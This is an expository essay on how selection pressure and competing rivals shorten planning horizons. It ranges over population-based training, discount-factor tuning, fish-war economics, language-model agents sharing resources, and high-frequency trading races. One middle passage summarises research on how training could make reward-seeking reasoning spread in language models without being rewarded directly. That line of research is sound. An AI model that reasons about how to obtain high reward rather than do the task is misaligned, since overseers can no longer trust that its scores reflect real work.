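FIRE PBT is based on the assumption that if two networks perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. This worked on ImageNet, where a run with four groups of eight networks and 18 evaluators reached 76.5% accuracy, practically the same as with the hand-tuned schedule. Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final performance than both ordinary population-based training and random search, though with only three runs per method.

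In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider it quite a strong assumption that short-term performance predicts long-term performance. They argue that long-term performance is best judged by measuring it directly, so their method, MF-PBT, trains some agents for longer between selections. It splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, with selection windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps.

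Agents can also copy from other groups, but the rules differ by direction. If an agent in a short-window group falls behind one in a longer-window group, it may copy both the network and the settings. An agent in a longer-window group may copy a better network from a short-window group, but it takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This lets the longer-window groups benefit from quick progress without inheriting a learning rate that dropped too early.

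Doulazmi and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated robots. The table gives the typical reward of the best agent across seven runs. Ordinary population-based training (PBT) used a window of one million steps.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
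| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Walker2D shows this most clearly. After 50 million steps, population-based training (PBT) was about 500 points ahead of random search. It gained only 48 more points over the next 950 million steps and finished more than 3,000 points behind. A developer who compared the two methods at 50 million steps would have chosen the one that finished with the lower score. Hopper is an exception, where PBT stayed slightly ahead throughout.

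The length of the window alone made a large difference. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT with each of the four windows separately, 50 million steps worked best for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Most of the longer windows also beat random search, which doesn't compare copies during training, so competition between copies was useful in these tasks as long as the comparisons didn't come too soon.

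Copying networks can also hold PBT back. In another experiment, all the agents kept the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only networks. PBT still sometimes fell behind agents that trained independently, because repeated copying filled the population with near-identical networks. If the early leaders had learned to run on one leg, as humanoid agents sometimes do, few agents with different networks were left to discover a better way of running.

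### Tuning the discount factor itself

None of these population-based experiments tuned γ. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) did so with another technique in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent updates its network parameters from θ to θ′ using the current training discount factor. The program then scores θ′ on fresh experience and calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed that score J:

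dJ/dγ = (∂J/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂γ).

The method repeatedly adjusts γ in the direction that improves the score. The score has its own fixed discount factor, which serves as the evaluation discount factor. On 57 Atari games, the method achieved the best results of its time.

Because the program evaluates γ by the effects of very recent updates, it is subject to the bias that Wu and colleagues described. A value of γ that slows learning now but helps much later may get no credit. This could happen even if the evaluation discount factor is close to 1, because that factor determines how the program weights rewards within the game, not how long it runs before evaluating an update.

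Later work tuned more settings and judged them over more updates. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) let the agent adjust many of its hyperparameters, including γ, and raised the median Atari score from 243% to 364% of human performance. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) addressed the short window directly. Its method first lets the agent learn for several more updates, then adjusts the settings so that the agent would reach a similar point sooner. This takes later progress into account without the computation needed to trace the effect of γ through every update.

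### Short-sighted selection and far-sighted agents

The selection program in population-based training (PBT) favours quick gains, but the agents it selects need not have a low discount factor (γ). A lower γ didn't cause the Walker2D agents to get stuck under PBT, because the program changed only their learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration. They could still plan as far ahead within an episode as the agents from random search.

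The selection window also penalises slow learning without penalising patience within an episode. A simulated robot's episode in these tasks lasts 1,000 steps by default, so a window of one million steps has room for a thousand episodes. An agent that sacrifices reward at step 10 to gain more at step 900 receives that gain long before the comparison. Selection would penalise this patience only if agents were compared before their plans had time to work, as can happen to firms and deployed systems judged on early results.

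Selection could still lower γ indirectly. Agents with little experience often learn better when trained with a lower discount factor, as Amit and colleagues found with simulated robots. A program that compares agents early in training might therefore keep the ones with low discount factors, much as it keeps the ones with low learning rates. If every agent's γ is already low by the time a higher one would be useful, the population may not recover easily.

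*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) directly tested selection on the discount factor, γ, and found that it favoured patience. It trained a population of simulated soccer players to compete against each other, while selection among them acted on their discount factors, learning rates and other settings. γ rose over the course of training, as the players progressed from random movement to chasing the ball and then to coordinated play. One environment can't establish a general rule, but the result shows that selection among rivals doesn't have to push γ down.

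### How traits spread through selection

The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, states when selection will lower the average discount factor. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait z changes in one round of selection by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of copies each agent leaves, including itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. Take four agents, two with γ = 0.9 and two with γ = 0.99. If one of the agents with 0.99 copies one of those with 0.9, the covariance is −0.0225, and the average γ falls from 0.945 to 0.9225.

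The equation doesn't depend on why the winner won. In population-based training, an agent copies all of the winner's settings together, so a low or high γ can spread because it happened to accompany a good learning rate or a network that did well by chance.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, where updates make some responses more likely instead of copying whole agents. In one experiment, the researchers constructed a trait that correlated with an action's quality but was not part of the reward function. They varied how strong the correlation was and how common the trait was at the start, then trained with GRPO. The equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very closely. A trait that appeared in none of the available actions could not spread, however strong its connection to reward.

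By the same logic, far-sighted reasoning could become more common in a language model without anyone rewarding it directly. Some of the model's answers would have to contain such reasoning, and those answers would have to tend to receive higher reward at the end of the episode.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how to get a high reward, over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, if training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diversity it needs. Planning far ahead or grabbing quick rewards could perhaps spread in a similar way if it raised scores in many of the training environments.

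In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it in experiments on several training set-ups and models. They hope such measurements will help settle a discussion that still rests mostly on qualitative arguments. Researchers could in principle use it to find out which pressures make far-sighted or short-sighted reasoning more common.

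## Rivals who may take the reward first

A trained agent may act sooner once it has rivals, even without further training or a change to its discount factor. In the examples below, all the agents are equally patient, and each would wait if it were alone.

### A fixed chance of losing the reward

Suppose a reward is worth 1 now and 2 in five steps' time. An agent with γ = 0.99 and no rivals values the later reward at 1.90, so it waits. Now add four rivals, each with a 0.05 chance per step of taking the reward. The reward survives a step only if all four miss it, so the as-if discount factor is

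0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 5. The later reward is now worth only 0.68 to the agent, so it takes the immediate reward of 1.

| Rivals | As-if discount factor, γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon | Effective horizon if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.94 | 17 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

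The calculation assumes that the rivals act independently. If all four run the same program and move at the same moments, the hazard rate is 0.05 rather than 0.19, and the horizon is 17 steps, as with a single rival. Counting competitors can therefore overstate the pressure on an agent.

Economists use the same device for firms deciding when to invest. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two versions. In one, rivals arrive at random, and the firm risks a sudden drop in profit. In the other, the firm can foresee their entry, and waiting has a steady cost. Both versions suggest earlier investment, but neither explains why the rivals enter when they do. The rivals may be weighing the same decision as the firm.

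### Preemption and the option to wait

Suppose a project costs 100 whether it is started this year or next, and only one firm can have it. It is worth 120 now. Next year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

Investing now yields 20. A firm that waits will invest only if the value rises to 180, so waiting yields 0.5 × 80 / 1.1 = 36.4. The advantage comes entirely from the freedom to drop a bad project, which economists call the *option to wait*. If the firm had to invest next year whatever happened, waiting would yield only 18.2.

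If a rival takes the project in the meantime with probability p, the expected value of waiting is 36.4 × (1 − p). This is less than the 20 from acting now once p exceeds 45%. A firm without rivals would act now only if its yearly discount factor were below 0.5, whereas a 10% interest rate corresponds to a factor of 0.91.

The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the project if both firms want it at the same time. The table shows what one firm can expect.

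| | Rival invests now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests now | 10 | 20 |
| Firm waits | 0 | 18.2 |

Each firm does better by investing now, whatever its rival does, so both invest now and expect 10 each. If both had waited, each would have expected 18.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though neither firm is impatient or mistaken about the future.

Real firms can often choose among many adoption dates. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the trade-off facing two firms that could adopt a cost-saving innovation. The first to adopt profits at the other's expense, but a firm that waits may pay less for the equipment. When the firms commit to their dates in advance, they adopt at different times.

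Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises payoffs when two firms compete to adopt a technology, but not generally when there are more. Suppose that adopting first is worth 10 in year 1, 20 in year 2, 30 in year 3 and 40 in year 4, while adopting second is always worth 20. A firm that was sure to be first would wait until year 4. But a rival that expected this would adopt slightly earlier, and the firm would then want to go earlier still. The undercutting stops only in year 2, when going first is worth no more than going second, so both firms end up with 20.

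Competition also makes firms invest sooner in models where several firms keep adding capacity. In these models, a lone investor facing an uncertain market waits until a project is worth well more than it costs. Competition removes most of the value of waiting, so firms invest when they can expect to do little better than break even.

But the option to wait can survive competition. Suppose that in the example above, both firms would earn 45 if they adopted together in year 5. Neither would then gain by adopting first and earning 40 or less. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that late joint adoption can be an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough.

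Even a large gain does not always start a race. In one variant of the model, some firms can innovate while others can only imitate, and no firm knows which kind its rival is. Very small doubts about the rival are enough to stop the firms from competing away the gains from waiting. In another variant, the technology keeps improving until a firm brings it to market. The firms may still race, but the later firm may instead earn more because it sells a better product. Whether competition speeds up investment therefore depends on how much a firm loses by coming second, and it may lose nothing.

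### The fish war

Rivals can also shorten planning horizons by each taking some of a reward that would otherwise grow. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models this with two countries that fish the same waters. The version here has n users.

At the start of a year, the stock of fish is x. Each user catches an amount c and gets utility log c, so each extra fish is worth less than the one before. If s fish are left after everyone has fished, next year's stock is s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user maximises the sum of its own utilities, discounted by a factor of β per year.

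Users choose their catch by looking at the current stock, and in equilibrium each takes a fixed share of it. If the stock is 1% larger this year, the user's catch is then 1% larger this year, about α% larger next year, α²% larger the year after, and so on. The discounted value of all this is proportional to

A = 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ).

The user keeps fishing until one more fish caught is worth exactly as much as one more fish left behind:

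1/c = αβA/s, which gives s = c · αβ/(1 − αβ).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.95, each user wants the remaining stock to be 5.9 times its own catch. This multiple doesn't depend on how many others are fishing. But all the users count the same remaining fish. A sole user catches one part and leaves 5.9, while five users catch five parts and leave 5.9. Since s + nc = x, the share of the stock left to grow is

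s/x = αβ / (n − (n−1)αβ).

A sole user leaves αβ, so dividing the share by α gives the as-if discount factor.

| Users | Share each one catches | Share left to grow | As-if discount factor | Effective horizon in years | Long-run stock, unfished = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 85.5% | 0.95 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 12.7% | 74.7% | 0.83 | 5.9 | 7 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 54.1% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 37.1% | 0.41 | 1.7 | 0.01 |

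When there are more users, each takes a smaller share of the stock, but the total share taken rises. This leaves the stock so small that everyone catches less in the long run. Two users together eventually catch about half as much per year as a sole user would, and five together catch about 5% as much.

The as-if factor also follows from the hazard formula. If one of five users leaves a fish behind, the other four will take 37% of whatever it adds to next year's stock. Multiplying 0.95 by the remaining 63% gives 0.60. Unlike in the first example, the hazard rate here depends on how much the users choose to catch.

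In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007) proved that adding users raises the total share caught in every game of this kind with a single equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share, whether or not the stock grows predictably. They also found that random growth leaves the catch unchanged when users have logarithmic utility. In their extended model, users who are more risk-averse than that catch less when growth is uncertain, and those who are less risk-averse catch more.

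A stock that would grow under a sole owner can die out when it is shared. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage. If that growth is 8% a year and the discount factor β is 0.95, the stock still grows by 2.6% a year after fishing by a sole owner. With two users, it shrinks by 2.3% a year until nothing is left.

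### Why more patience is not enough

Making the users more patient helps, but not enough to match a sole owner. With α = 0.9, even as β approaches 1, five users leave at most 64% of the stock to grow, and two leave at most 82%. A sole owner leaves 85.5% even with β = 0.95. Two users would need a β above 1 to match that, which means caring more about next year's catch than about this year's.

A patient user values next year's stock highly, but rivals will still take their share of it. Patient rivals catch less, which reduces this hazard somewhat but doesn't remove it.

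How much patience helps depends on how the stock grows. If growth is proportional (α = 1), five users with β = 0.99 leave 95% of the stock, and this share approaches 100% as β approaches 1. The result also depends on users responding only to the current stock. Users who remember past catches can punish overfishing, and *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) shows when such punishment sustains the best outcome in the fish war.

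### Ownership, binding plans and quotas

Property rights remove the problem. If five users can divide a lake into five separate ponds, no one else will catch the fish that a user leaves behind, so each user leaves 85.5% of its own stock. An exclusive right also works for the investment project. If the two firms draw lots today for the sole right to build, the winner can safely wait, and each firm expects 18.2 from the draw instead of 10 from the race. These rights have to be enforceable, however, and the problem would return if fish could swim between the ponds.

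Amir and Nannerup propose another solution that keeps the stock shared. Each user submits a plan of its catches, in tonnes, for all future years, and a regulator holds everyone to these plans. In the model, the outcome is as good as full cooperation even though the users choose selfishly, because the others' tonnages are fixed and a fish left behind can no longer increase anyone else's catch. The hazard rate therefore falls to zero without changing the users' patience.

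Also, no user can gain by departing from its plan if the others keep to theirs. Amir and Nannerup contrast this with ordinary quotas, which give each user a reason to exceed its limit as long as the others obey. Suppose two users with α = 0.9 and β = 0.95 each have a quota equal to the ideal 7.25% of the current stock. If one obeys, the other does best by catching 13.4%, almost twice its quota.

Users have a reason to cheat on the quotas in this example because the quotas rise and fall with the stock. A quota in tonnes, fixed for years in advance at the ideal level, would work like a binding plan. But regulators usually base catch limits on surveys of the current stock, which is sensible when nobody can predict how many fish there will be. Amir and Nannerup's result holds only if growth is predictable and users affect each other only through the stock and not, for example, through the price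 of fish. Where these conditions fail, quotas need outside enforcement. With enough of it, regulators can use quotas to limit the catch to any level they choose.

### Learning agents in a shared orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents that learn by trial and error would fall into the same trap. The agents moved around a grid and collected apples. The chance that a picked apple would grow back at each step depended on the number of other apples nearby: 10% with more than four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An area picked bare stayed bare until the game restarted, which happened about every 1,000 steps. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99.

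A single agent learned a sustainable, near-optimal way of harvesting. In a group of twelve, learning at first made things worse. During the first 900 games or so, the agents moved clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. The lone agent had a smaller map, so the comparison isn't exact, but the map and discount factor stayed the same throughout the group's decline.

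The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. They ignored it at first, but once apples became scarce they learned to use it against competitors. With fewer agents picking at any time, the orchard recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. In a version without the beam, the agents kept depleting the apples.

To study exclusion more directly, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map. This fits the theory about property rights, since the agent with the beam was no more patient than the others. On maps with walled areas, where every agent had a beam, inequality was greatest where the entrances were easiest to guard. On one of these maps, the first agent to learn to keep others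 out stayed ahead permanently.

### Language models that share a resource

Agents that run on language models can talk to each other and reason about the future before they act. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether this helps agents preserve a shared resource. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit, but it collapses for good if it falls below five tonnes. Two other scenarios, about grazing and river pollution, use the same mathematics.

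In a fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five agents share a lake. Each can catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 120 tonnes over the simulated year, but if they empty the lake in the first month, they get only 20 tonnes each. Most of the fifteen models tested never made the resource last twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Overuse rose by 22% when the four most successful models could not talk to each other. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

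These failures are weak evidence for the fish-war mechanism, because the models were also bad at the task without rivals. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when asked in isolation how much to harvest. Telling the agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink lengthened survival by four months on average, although it did not change their incentives. Shallow lookahead therefore explains much of the result. All of these models are now long out of date.

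*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with calculated benchmarks, which helps to distinguish between the explanations. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each had to keep their own electricity supply going, using a private battery and a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that a run would last 24 rounds. The researchers kept total demand on the reserve at 11 kWh per round and varied how fast the reserve could refill.

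When the reserve could replace at least 11 kWh per round, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Over 90% of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run and fell on the same agents that had caused it.

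Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated how purely self-interested agents would act with different discount factors (γ). The agents preserved the reserve at γ = 0.94 and above and drained it at 0.90. The language models drained it about as much as agents with γ between 0.90 and 0.92 would. The researchers don't treat this range as a measure of the models' own discount factors, because poor planning or a faulty understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior.

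In this setting, unlike in the fish war, patience would have been enough, probably because the calculated agents follow fixed policies and never draw more than they need. Energy that one agent leaves in the reserve therefore doesn't lead the others to draw more, much as in Amir and Nannerup's binding plans. Rivalry shortens horizons most when rivals take more as soon as more is available.

At the highest level of scarcity, telling the models to think harder had mixed effects. Gemini's average shortfall below the level at which the reserve refills fastest shrank from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did no better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises earlier work by Willis and colleagues (2025), in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. Both results suggest that looking further ahead can help when agents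 fail to foresee the damage.

Language-model agents can also try to write the rules that the theory recommends. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, propose laws written as short computer programs, and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for catching too much, move fish between agents, or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the fishery cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing someone, but they almost never passed them.

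## High-frequency trading and the race to act sooner

Financial markets are probably the best-documented case of automated decision makers racing each other. High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and exchanges log the programs' messages to the microsecond. Decades earlier, economists had explained why traders who know the same secret lose out by waiting to act on it.

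### One informed trader

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) modelled a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price after seeing the total of all orders, but they can't tell which came from the insider. Heavy buying may mean the insider has good news, so the market makers raise the price by λ for every share of net buying.

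Suppose there is only one round of trading. If the share is worth v and starts at price p₀, an insider who buys x shares expects to earn

(v − p₀ − λx) · x,

which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ. With a gap of $10 and a λ of one cent, the insider buys 500 shares, pushes the price up by $5 on average and earns $2,500. Buying more would drive the price too close to the true value.

When there are many rounds of trading, a share bought now also raises the price of every share the insider buys later. The insider therefore buys a little at a time and hides these purchases among the noise traders' orders. As the rounds get closer together, the secret enters the price at a constant rate, and the price doesn't fully reflect it until the close. Trading slowly is profitable because nobody else can use the secret in the meantime.

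### Why a second informed trader ends the waiting

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modeled several traders who have the same private information. The equations in their follow-up, *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994), can be used to calculate how fast trading reveals that information. The table shows a day with four rounds of trading. "Hidden" is the market makers' remaining uncertainty about the share's value, measured by its variance.

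| Informed traders | Hidden after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 64% | 44% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% | 10% | 3% |

None of these traders discounts the future, and all of them look ahead to the end of the day.

Competition weakens the incentive to wait, starting from the last round and working backwards. In round 4, there is no later round to save for. In round 3, a lone insider holds back because each share bought now raises the price in round 4. With two traders, one who holds back in round 3 still keeps the round 4 price lower, but the rival can buy at that price too. The rival is also buying in round 3, so the price rises whether or not the first trader holds back. Each therefore buys more in round 3 than a lone insider would. That leaves less profit for later, which weakens the reason to wait in round 2, and so on back to the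 first round.

More frequent trading helps a lone insider but hurts two competing insiders. If the day has 100 rounds, a lone insider still has about 90% of the secret left after ten. With two insiders, each round reveals about 47% of what is still hidden, and more near the end of the day, so less than 0.2% remains after ten rounds. If the day had 1,000 rounds, those ten would take up only the first hundredth of it, so in the limit the secret comes out immediately. The two insiders also compete away most of their profit. With 100 rounds, their combined earnings are less than a fifth of what a lone insider would earn.

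Both traders would gain if they could agree to trade slowly, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement and trading faster. Traders who meet repeatedly may still learn to hold back, as learning algorithms have done in simulated markets.

Traders may hurry for reasons other than competition. In Holden and Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, even a lone insider trades fast if it dislikes risk, because the prices of later trades are uncertain. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which a lone insider receives new information every period. Trading slowly doesn't get this insider better prices, so a little impatience or a small risk of a leak is enough to make it trade fast.

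### When traders know different things

Suppose one trader has studied a company's sales and another its costs. If the first buys heavily, market makers see only that somebody is buying. The second can subtract their own orders from the total and so learn more about what the first knows. Aggressive trading therefore reveals more to the rival than to the market makers, and each trader would like the other to go first. Vives calls this a *waiting game* and traces it to work by Foster and Viswanathan in 1996. The less the traders' information overlapped, the less of it their trading revealed in the price.

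When traders' private information partly overlaps, they first compete hard over what they share. Later in the day, the information still hidden is mostly what they disagree about, and they trade more cautiously. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous-time version of this model. They proved that from some date onwards, prices are less informative with competing informed traders than they would be with only one. Near the end, so much information remains hidden that the market approaches complete illiquidity, where even a small order would move the price enormously.

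Whether competition makes traders act sooner depends on how similar their information is, as well as on how many traders are competing. Holden and Subrahmanyam thought their assumption of identical information suited company insiders, who tend to know the same things, better than security analysts. The assumption suits programs that react to the same public price feed even better.

### Cables, microwaves and a prize that stayed the same

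A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both track the S&P 500 share index. When the futures price jumps, every professional trader knows that the fund will follow. For a few milliseconds, somebody in New York is still offering the fund at the old price, and the first program to accept the offer makes an almost certain profit. Profiting by reacting to public price information a fraction of a second before others do is called *latency arbitrage*.

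Early cables between New York and Chicago followed railway lines and went around mountains, and a signal's round trip took 16 milliseconds. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the time to 13 milliseconds. Microwave links then cut it to 10, then 9, then 8.5, as Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) report in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The speed of light limits the round trip to about 8 milliseconds, so little was left to gain on this route. Firms also pay for *co-location*, the placement of their servers next to the exchange's. According to International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026), firms have also competed to buy disused NATO sites for their radio masts.

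Budish and colleagues studied two securities that track the S&P 500, using exchange data from 2005 to 2011. Over an hour or a minute, the two prices moved almost perfectly together. Over ten milliseconds, the median correlation of their price changes in 2011 was 0.09, and over one millisecond it was below 0.01. The brief gaps between the prices created about a thousand arbitrage opportunities a day, worth roughly $300 each, or around $75 million a year.

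The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. If opportunities vanish at a constant rate, the chance of one vanishing in a given millisecond rose from about 0.7% to 9.4%, and the effective horizon of a trader who cares only about catching them fell from 140 milliseconds to 11. Faster trading made the opportunities harder to catch, but not smaller or rarer. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout, and the number of opportunities varied a lot, but almost entirely with market volatility.

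Budish and colleagues blame the design of modern exchanges, which process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Suppose ten firms see the same price jump in Chicago. One of them has an offer standing in New York and tries to cancel it, while the other nine try to accept it. If each is equally likely to arrive first, then nine times out of ten another firm accepts the outdated offer before it is cancelled. Traders call this *sniping*. To cover the expected loss, firms that post offers charge investors a wider *spread*, the gap between the prices at which the firms buy and sell.

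The ten firms all have the same information, unlike Kyle's insider. Their spending on speed is a prisoner's dilemma like the investment race in the previous section, with equipment costs added.

### How failed orders reveal a race

Ordinary market data leaves out attempts to trade that came too late, so it can't show how often firms race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoids this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the UK's financial regulator had requested. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest listed companies, sent over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

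A sniper typically sends an order that the exchange must fill at once or cancel. If someone else has already taken the offer, the order fails and the exchange sends a failure message. A firm that tries to withdraw its offer too late gets an error message. The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded while another failed. They took the times from a single clock on the outer edge of the exchange's network, where a firm's own equipment can no longer affect how fast its message travels.

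Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. When the researchers allowed up to three milliseconds between the messages, the figure rose to 44%.

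Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the sniping by volume but posted only 42% of the offers that snipers took, so much of the snipers' money came from firms outside the top six.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when measured against the price one second later. Together, though, these small sums came to about a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade, and around 0.005% of the value traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that it is worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks in one country. Even if it is right, the cost is too small to matter to an ordinary household's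 savings, as they acknowledge, though large investors would notice it.

### Haldane's warning and the Flash Crash

Trading costs fell substantially as markets became electronic, partly because fast firms competed with one another. Haldane (2011), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, accepted in his speech *The race to zero* that spreads had narrowed, in some markets by a factor of ten. He was concerned about markets under stress, when fast firms can withdraw their offers at once and slower investors may be unwilling to step in because trading against fast firms has become risky or unprofitable for them. He called the result a "tragedy of the commons", in which a race that each firm has reason to join makes prices less stable for everyone. High-frequency trading also shortened the average time investors hold a share, but that average can fall without any long-term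 investor becoming less patient.

Haldane's main example was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the main US share indexes, already down that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. He said high-frequency traders had been "adding liquidity during a monsoon and absorbing it during a drought".

The joint report that the two US market regulators published that September describes how a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. The futures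 price stopped falling when the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

On this account, the fast firms made the crash worse but didn't start it. A later model by Kyle and co-authors also emphasizes the seller's role. In it, a trader who sells faster than the equilibrium rate temporarily pushes the price down, causing a flash crash even if the share's value hasn't changed. The selling program sold quickly because of how its owner had set it up, not because a rival was about to take its chance to sell.

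### The race in 2025 and 2026

Trading firms now race one another inside the exchange's own buildings. Programmable chips respond to a price change within tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a handful of leading firms need only about nine, according to a supplier quoted in Global Trading's *The need for speed* (2025). Light travels less than three metres in that time. The nine-nanosecond figure measures a machine's reaction time, so it isn't comparable with the 8.5-millisecond journey between Chicago and New York. The magazine also analysed 2.3 billion orders for futures on the DAX, the German share index, at Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange. The share that traders modified within a millisecond rose from 11% in 2019 to over 17% in 2024.

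Some firms now use *speculative triggering*, in which a chip begins to transmit an order while the message with the new price is still coming in. If the price turns out not to be worth trading on, the chip directs the rest of the order to an address where the exchange's network discards it.

Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accused the exchange Eurex of letting some firms stream millions of malformed data packets to it so that they could use the opening part of a packet already under way for a real order, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Mosaic's tests suggested that this saved up to 6.4 nanoseconds, which made a firm four times as likely to be first. Mosaic estimated that the practice cost other participants up to €100 million. Eurex rejected the allegations, and a German court dismissed the case on procedural grounds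 without deciding who was right.

Eurex (2025) then announced that from 20 April 2026 its existing message limits would also cover such incomplete packets. Market participants told Global Trading that this amounted to a ban, while Eurex said it was only clarifying how it enforced its limits. Global Trading reported that early in 2026 the New York Stock Exchange, the Hong Kong exchange and the US exchange operator Cboe clarified that they prohibit the practice. In March, however, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended Cboe's rule after a traders' group objected.

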